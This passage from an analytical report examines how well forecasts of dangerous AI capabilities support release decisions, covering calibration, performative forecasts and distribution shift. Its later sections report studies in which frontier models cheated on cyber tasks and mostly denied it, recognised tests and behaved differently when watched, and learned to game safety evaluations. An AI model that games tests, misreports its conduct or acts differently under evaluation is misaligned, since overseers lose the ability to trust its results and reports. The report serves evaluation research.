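| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
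| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

This study measures calibration directly, unlike the contests between forecasters. The forecasts had an expected calibration error of 0.513, meaning they were about 51 percentage points too high on average. The model had weeks to work instead of a session or two, which should have helped it.

The ranking was much better than the probabilities. When a problem the model resolved was paired with one it didn't, the resolved problem had the higher forecast 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model resolved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. Evaluators with a limited budget could therefore use a model's self-assessment to decide which dangerous tasks to test first.

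The model chose only problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, so the study offers no evidence about forecasts of 1% or 5%. This selection doesn't excuse the error, because full calibration applies to every forecast separately. A fully calibrated model would have resolved more than half of the problems however it picked them.

Models can also underestimate the pace of scientific progress. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4, on questions built from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. The models could often identify the method behind an advance. But when asked whether a described advance would happen, none got more than 53% right, and answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. All six also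 predicted dates that were too late, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4.

The late dates need the same caution as the human ones. Wu and colleagues took the events from published papers, so they could not include advances that were still to come. Even a perfect forecaster would have looked too slow on these events, because it would have given some of them a fair chance of taking longer.

### Rare successes in evaluation runs

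Evaluators can also estimate the probability of a dangerous success by testing a finished model repeatedly. But such a success may be too rare to appear in the tests. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 test attempts will all fail, but attackers who made a million attempts would succeed about 100 times.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark and colleagues tested two methods of estimating how often a model succeeds at a task. With the milestone method, evaluators divide the task into stages, estimate the chance of completing each one and multiply those chances together. With the expert method, the model suggests several actions at each step and a human expert picks the most promising. Evaluators then reduce the resulting success rate to allow for the expert's help. Both methods gave steadier estimates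 than counting successes, but the milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many tasks, and the expert method underestimated it even more severely on every task tested.

Multiplying the success rates of a task's stages can underestimate how often a model completes the task. Suppose a task has three stages and a model completes each 10% of the time, which gives an estimated success rate of 0.1%. If the model also reaches the goal by a different route in 1% of its attempts, the true rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the estimate.

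In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimated, for each of many requests, the probability that a model would respond in an undesirable way, such as by helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of requests, and extended the trend. This predicted the emergence of several such behaviours across up to a thousandfold increase in the number of requests.

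Unlike almost everything else in the record, this method deals with very low probabilities, but each is the probability that a single request produces a particular response. A developer could use them to estimate how often a released model will misbehave, but would still have to judge whether the misbehaviour amounts to a capability that crosses the threshold.

### The cost of a consistent underestimate

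Suppose a forecaster of dangerous capabilities gives forecasts that are too low, as human forecasters of AI usually have. In this invented example, the true frequency is always three times the forecast. As before, releasing a capable model loses 100, holding any model loses 1, and the action cutoff is 1%.

| Forecast | Models | True frequency | Loss from releasing | Loss from holding | Choice based on the forecast |
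|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 600 | 0.6% | 360 | 600 | Release |
| 0.5% | 300 | 1.5% | 450 | 300 | Release |
| 2% | 100 | 6% | 600 | 100 | Hold |

A developer that trusts the forecasts expects to lose 370 but actually loses 910. It could not have avoided most of the difference, because the models were more dangerous than it thought. It makes the wrong decision only on the 300 models in the middle row, and holding them would have reduced the loss by 150.

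With larger errors, trusting the forecasts soon becomes worse than ignoring them. If the true frequency were ten times the forecast, trusting the forecasts would lose 2,800, while holding every model would still lose 1,000.

If the true probabilities are three times the forecasts, a developer with a 1% cutoff behaves as though its cutoff were 3%. It could correct for this by tripling the forecasts or by lowering the cutoff to a third of 1%. Since the forecasts still put the models in the right order, either change would lead to the best decisions.

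### Correcting a known bias

How much the correction helps depends on how accurately the developer has estimated the bias. If the forecaster in the example had already learned from past mistakes, the 300 models with a forecast of 0.5% would really have a frequency of 0.5%. Releasing them would lose 150, but a developer that tripled the forecasts would hold them and lose 300. The needless correction therefore adds 150 to the loss, as much as failing to make a necessary one. If the bias either remains in full or is gone, the developer should triple the forecasts only if it thinks the bias more likely than not remains.

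Forecasters do learn from their errors. Todd attributes the early misses to two mistakes, including giving too little weight to the faster trend that began in 2024, and reports better results after correcting both at the end of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average expectation of AI's impact by 2040 also rose among LEAP experts and superforecasters who answered the same question nine months apart. A developer that scaled up the newer forecasts by the size of the older errors might correct for the same errors twice.

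The bias also depends on the subject. Forecasters in the Epoch AI survey underestimated scores on Cybench by 20 points and overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified by seven, for the same models in the same year. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the institute's research plans, explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. An expert could therefore expect AI to gain a biological capability later than it will and also overestimate the chance of an epidemic, and nobody knows which error is larger.

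Statisticians usually correct forecasts by adjusting their odds. If $p$ is the original forecast and $q$ the corrected one, they use past cases to choose $a$ and $b$ in

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=a+b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Changing $a$ moves all the forecasts up or down, while changing $b$ spreads them out or pulls them together. The conjecture study has no forecasts below 50%, so its data can't be used to check which correction is right for lower ones. Suppose an evaluator keeps $b$ at 1 and picks $a$ so that the average forecast of 61.7% becomes the observed 10.3%. A new forecast of 20% then becomes 1.8%. If the evaluator instead fits both $a$ and $b$ to the bands at 50–59% and 80–89%, the same forecast becomes 0.4%. A developer with a 1% cutoff would hold the model under the first correction and release it under the second.

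Even with plenty of data, correcting a forecast's bias may improve it only modestly. Prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) tried to correct this bias using 11,435 older markets. In newer markets, correcting the final prices lowered their Brier score by only 1.5%, and correcting prices from one day after a market opened lowered it by 2.5%. Brier scores can understate improvements near a low cutoff, so a developer might gain more than these figures suggest. But the developer would have to estimate its correction from a handful of models instead of thousands of markets.

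## Do past results carry over to the next model?

The guarantee for calibrated forecasts covers the next model only if that model belongs to the same population as the earlier ones. A change in the population, called a distribution shift, could happen because a developer's response to a forecast changes the outcome, because a new model gains more than older ones did from extra computing power and better tools, or because the new model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

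### When a forecast changes the outcome

Doctors often use forecasts to decide whom to treat, and the treatment then changes the patient's outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients needless radiotherapy. It uses the tumour's growth rate to forecast each patient's chance of surviving six months, and treats only the patients with the best chances. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, as forecast, and the forecasts distinguish short from long survival even better than before, so checking their accuracy would not reveal the harm.

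Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose a developer adds safeguards whenever the forecast probability that a release will cause serious harm is above 1%. A forecaster gives each of 1,000 models a 5% chance of causing such harm, which is correct for a release without safeguards.

1. The developer adds safeguards to all the models. This cuts the frequency of harm to 0.5%, so five releases cause harm instead of 50.
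2. An analyst checks the record, finds that the forecasts were ten times too high, and recalibrates them. Similar models now get a forecast of 0.5%.
3. Since 0.5% is below the cutoff, the developer drops the safeguards.
4. The frequency of harm returns to 5%, and 50 of the next 1,000 releases cause harm.

The analyst mistook the safeguards' success for the forecaster's error. No forecast can be correct here, because any forecast above 1% leads to a frequency of 0.5% and any forecast below 1% leads to one of 5%.

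Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. Suppose forecasts are calibrated on past patients, and a hospital then starts using them to choose treatments. The forecasts can stay calibrated only if, for every kind of patient, the treatment either stayed the same or made no difference. If $f(x)$ is the forecast for patients of kind $x$, calibration before and after requires

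$$P_{\text{before}}(Y=1\mid x)=f(x)=P_{\text{after}}(Y=1\mid x),$$

so the frequency of the outcome can't have changed. A forecast that was calibrated both before and after people began to act on it has therefore changed nothing.

The proof assumes that there are only two kinds of patient and that the old policy treated everyone or no one. If several kinds of patient received the same forecast, benefits to some could offset harm to others, and the forecast could stay calibrated even though the treatment changed outcomes.

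How well the forecasts rank cases is no better a sign of success. Suppose safeguards prevent nine tenths of the harm from models with a forecast of 5%, while models with a forecast of 0.8% get no safeguards. The models with the lower forecast now cause more harm, so the forecasts seem to rank the models in the wrong order. Abandoning the forecasts for that reason would mean giving up a policy that worked for the riskier models. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly chooses which doctors see the forecasts and compares how their patients fare, but there are too few frontier developers for a trial like that.

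According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people's reactions to a forecast would make it wrong. In 1954, Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be correct. Their proofs require the outcome to change gradually with the forecast, but in the example the outcome jumps when the forecast reaches 1%.

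Perdomo proves that a forecaster who randomises can come close to passing broad classes of calibration tests however the outcomes react. In the example, the forecaster could say 0.99% one time in nine and 1.01% otherwise. The developer would then leave the safeguards off one model in nine, and the overall frequency of harm would be

$$\tfrac{1}{9}\times 5\% + \tfrac{8}{9}\times 0.5\% = 1\%,$$

which matches the average forecast almost exactly. But there would be twice as much harm as if the developer always added safeguards. Perdomo likewise warns that calibrated forecasts of this kind can be undesirable, and may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

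These forecasts aren't decision-calibrated either, because 5% of the models released without safeguards cause harm. No forecaster could be decision-calibrated in this case, because the developer's response to a forecast always moves the frequency of harm to the other side of the cutoff.

### A separate forecast for each action

The forecaster can avoid the problem by giving two forecasts, 5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Both remain correct whatever the developer does. As Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) explain in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the developer's decision about safeguards. It would fail if, for example, a published forecast of 5% attracted people who wanted to misuse the model.

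Conditional forecasts are harder to check because only the forecast for the chosen action resolves. As with the pauses that Abaluck proposes, nobody finds out how much harm a model that was held back would have caused, so overly cautious forecasts can go uncorrected indefinitely. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 models a 5% chance of causing harm when the true frequency is 0.5%. If the developer holds them all back, no outcome will show that the forecast was too high. If the forecaster had instead underestimated the risk and the developer had released the models, the resulting harm would eventually have exposed the error.

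A forecaster can also exploit the fact that forecasts about actions not taken are never tested. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict and so forecasts a terrible jam there. Everyone takes Route B, where the forecaster is accurate, and the false forecast is never tested. Similarly, a forecaster who is unsure about a model could call it very dangerous, knowing that the developer will then hold it back. If the developer always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule can ensure that honest forecasts for the other actions score strictly better than dishonest ones.

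One answer is to pay forecasters according to how well the developer's decision turns out. They would then have no reason to scare the developer away from a good release. But all forecasts that lead to the same decision earn the same payment, so this scheme doesn't guarantee accurate numbers.

Another option is to choose actions partly at random, so that every forecast has some chance of resolving. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision maker must then sometimes take an action that looks worse. A developer that released one in 100 of the models it would otherwise withhold would need 3,000 such models to observe 30 outcomes, and it would be knowingly releasing models it considered too dangerous. The paper proposes forecasting observable proxies instead. For instance, a forecaster could predict whether a model will be able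 to guide novices through a harmless laboratory procedure, which evaluators can check even if the developer withholds the model.

These problems affect forecasts of capability less than forecasts of harm. Holding back a model doesn't remove its capability, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain. A forecast of capability can therefore be calibrated both before and after developers act on it and still be useful, because their decision changes the loss rather than the outcome. The theorem about patients doesn't count against such forecasts, since a medical treatment is useful only if it changes the outcome.

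The decision can still affect what people learn about a capability. Users may discover abilities that evaluators missed, but only if the model is released. A developer might also respond to a high forecast by retraining the model, which could change the capability itself.

### Abilities that evaluations miss

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts and weaker tools than later users will have. In that case, the test result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

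McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured part of this gap in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger budgets of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
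|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the gain was also only about 0.3 points. The averages for mathematics and expert knowledge hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on just 12 problems. Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points over the first answer. In half of the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. This can be realistic for hacking, because a hacker often sees at once whether an attack has worked.

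The results for cybersecurity are more worrying. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Even these evaluations did not measure the models' full ability. McFadyen and colleagues describe their methods as deliberately simple, and they did not test fine-tuning (training a model further for a particular task), which could raise scores again.

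Newer models tend to reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while later ones generally kept improving. Evaluations with a fixed budget may therefore understate each generation's capabilities by more than the last's. Forecasters could learn to allow for a constant gap, such as 12 points for every model, but a growing one would be harder to correct for.

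Suppose that 0.5% of past models with a certain score had a dangerous capability. Of the new models with that score, 90% are like the old ones, but the other 10% could do much better with a larger budget, and 15% of that group have the capability. The overall frequency among the new models is then 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 15%, or 1.95%. A developer that releases models only when the risk is below 1%, and that relied on the old record, would wrongly release them all.

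Scores can also be too high. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that all five frontier models the AI Security Institute tested for cheating did so on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A score obtained by cheating may overstate a model's skill at the intended task, so even the lower bound isn't certain.

### Models that recognise tests

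Some models that can tell tests from real use also "alter their behaviour accordingly", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best. These scores measure how well models recognise tests when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted.

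Developers' system cards give some evidence of how often models recognise tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li and colleagues cite, reports that the share of cases where the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a share of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one evaluation. It also cites internal signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in a software benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Models may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the figures for what they say are lower bounds on recognition.

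It is less clear that recognizing a test changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. But the study found no systematic influence of such suspicion on outcomes, and the two kinds of episode may have differed in other ways.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied made safe decisions less often in evaluations than in comparable real situations, so an evaluation can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect, improving its behavior if the stated purpose was correct and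 worsening it if the purpose was wrong.

A small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, suggests that past results may not carry over to the next model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with or without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, adding the line cut the rate from 34% to 7%. Someone who tested only the earlier model would have concluded that the line made little difference.

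Nearly all of this evidence is about conduct, such as cheating or taking unsafe actions. It doesn't show that current models hide dangerous knowledge in capability tests. Evaluators still take the possibility of distorted results seriously. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the test.

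Even a modest change in how often a test detects a capability can reverse a decision. Let $b$ be the share of models with the capability and $d$ the share of those that the test detects. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability that a model has the capability after a clean result is

$$\frac{b(1-d)}{b(1-d)+1-b}.$$

Suppose 5% of models have a dangerous capability. If a test detects 90% of them, a model with a clean result has about a 0.5% chance of having the capability, and a developer with a 1% cutoff should release it. If the next generation recognises the test and detection falls to 30%, that chance rises to about 3.6%, and the developer should not release the model. The decision changes if detection falls below about 81%. To decide, the developer needs the detection rate for its new model, which results from past models can't provide.

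### Grouping similar models

Calibrating forecasts within groups of similar models can help if the mix of models changes but the groups themselves don't. In one hypothetical example, a capability is more common among models that readily recognise tests.

| | Frequency of the capability | Share of past models | Share of new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely recognise tests | 0.2% | 80% | 20% |
| Often recognise tests | 3% | 20% | 80% |
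| All models | | 0.76% have the capability | 2.44% have the capability |

A forecaster who relied on the old average would forecast 0.76% for every new model, and a developer with a 1% cutoff would release them all. A forecaster who was calibrated within each group would still be right about the new models, and the developer would hold back those that often recognise tests.

The difficulty is choosing the groups. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 came from the same company about two months apart, yet they responded very differently to the line about a benchmark. In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models did. Anyone grouping models by company or country would have missed both changes.

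Evaluators could group models by measured traits instead, such as how well they recognise tests or how much they gain from a larger budget. But dividing 30 fully resolved models into five equal groups would leave only six in each. Even if none of the six had the capability, evaluators could be 95% confident only that fewer than 39% of models of that kind have it. A new model may also recognise tests better than any earlier one, and so fit no existing group.

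### Testing again after release

A developer can repeat its evaluations after release, when users have found better prompts and tools. This makes the first forecast less important, provided the developer can still withdraw the model or strengthen its safeguards. Suppose re-evaluation would catch a dangerous model early enough to prevent 60% of the harm. The loss from a wrong release then falls from 100 to 40, while the loss from holding the model back remains 1, so the action cutoff rises from 1% to 2.5%. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't take it back, and the cutoff stays much closer to 1%.

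Running the same test in the same way would probably miss the same abilities. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a wide range of budgets, which would show before release whether a model was still improving as the budget grew. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between models' behaviour in evaluations and in real use.

However, Ziosi and colleagues find that monitoring after release is still largely voluntary, fragmented and poorly standardised. It may also provide evidence only after the harm has happened.

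### Allowing for a different population

The worst-case rule can also account for distribution shift if the developer widens the set of possible truths. The developer could allow the true frequency among new models to be up to $k$ times the forecast, rather than assuming that past frequencies still apply. It would then hold any model for which $k$ times the forecast is above the cutoff.

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 500 have a forecast of 0.2%, 400 have 0.5% and 100 have 5%. Suppose the forecasts were fully calibrated for past models.

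| Largest factor allowed ($k$) | Models released | Loss if past frequencies still apply | Worst-case loss | Worst-case loss from trusting the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 500 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,100 |

Using a factor of three reduces the developer's worst-case loss by 200 but adds 200 to the loss if nothing has changed.

The developer can't get the factor from its calibration record, because the factor describes how the next model might differ from that record. The developer could estimate it from other evidence, such as how much scores rise with a larger budget or how well the model recognises tests. In the example where detection fell from 90% to 30%, the probability after a clean result rose almost sevenfold. But with any factor above five, the developer would hold all 1,000 models, and the forecasts would no longer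 affect its decision.
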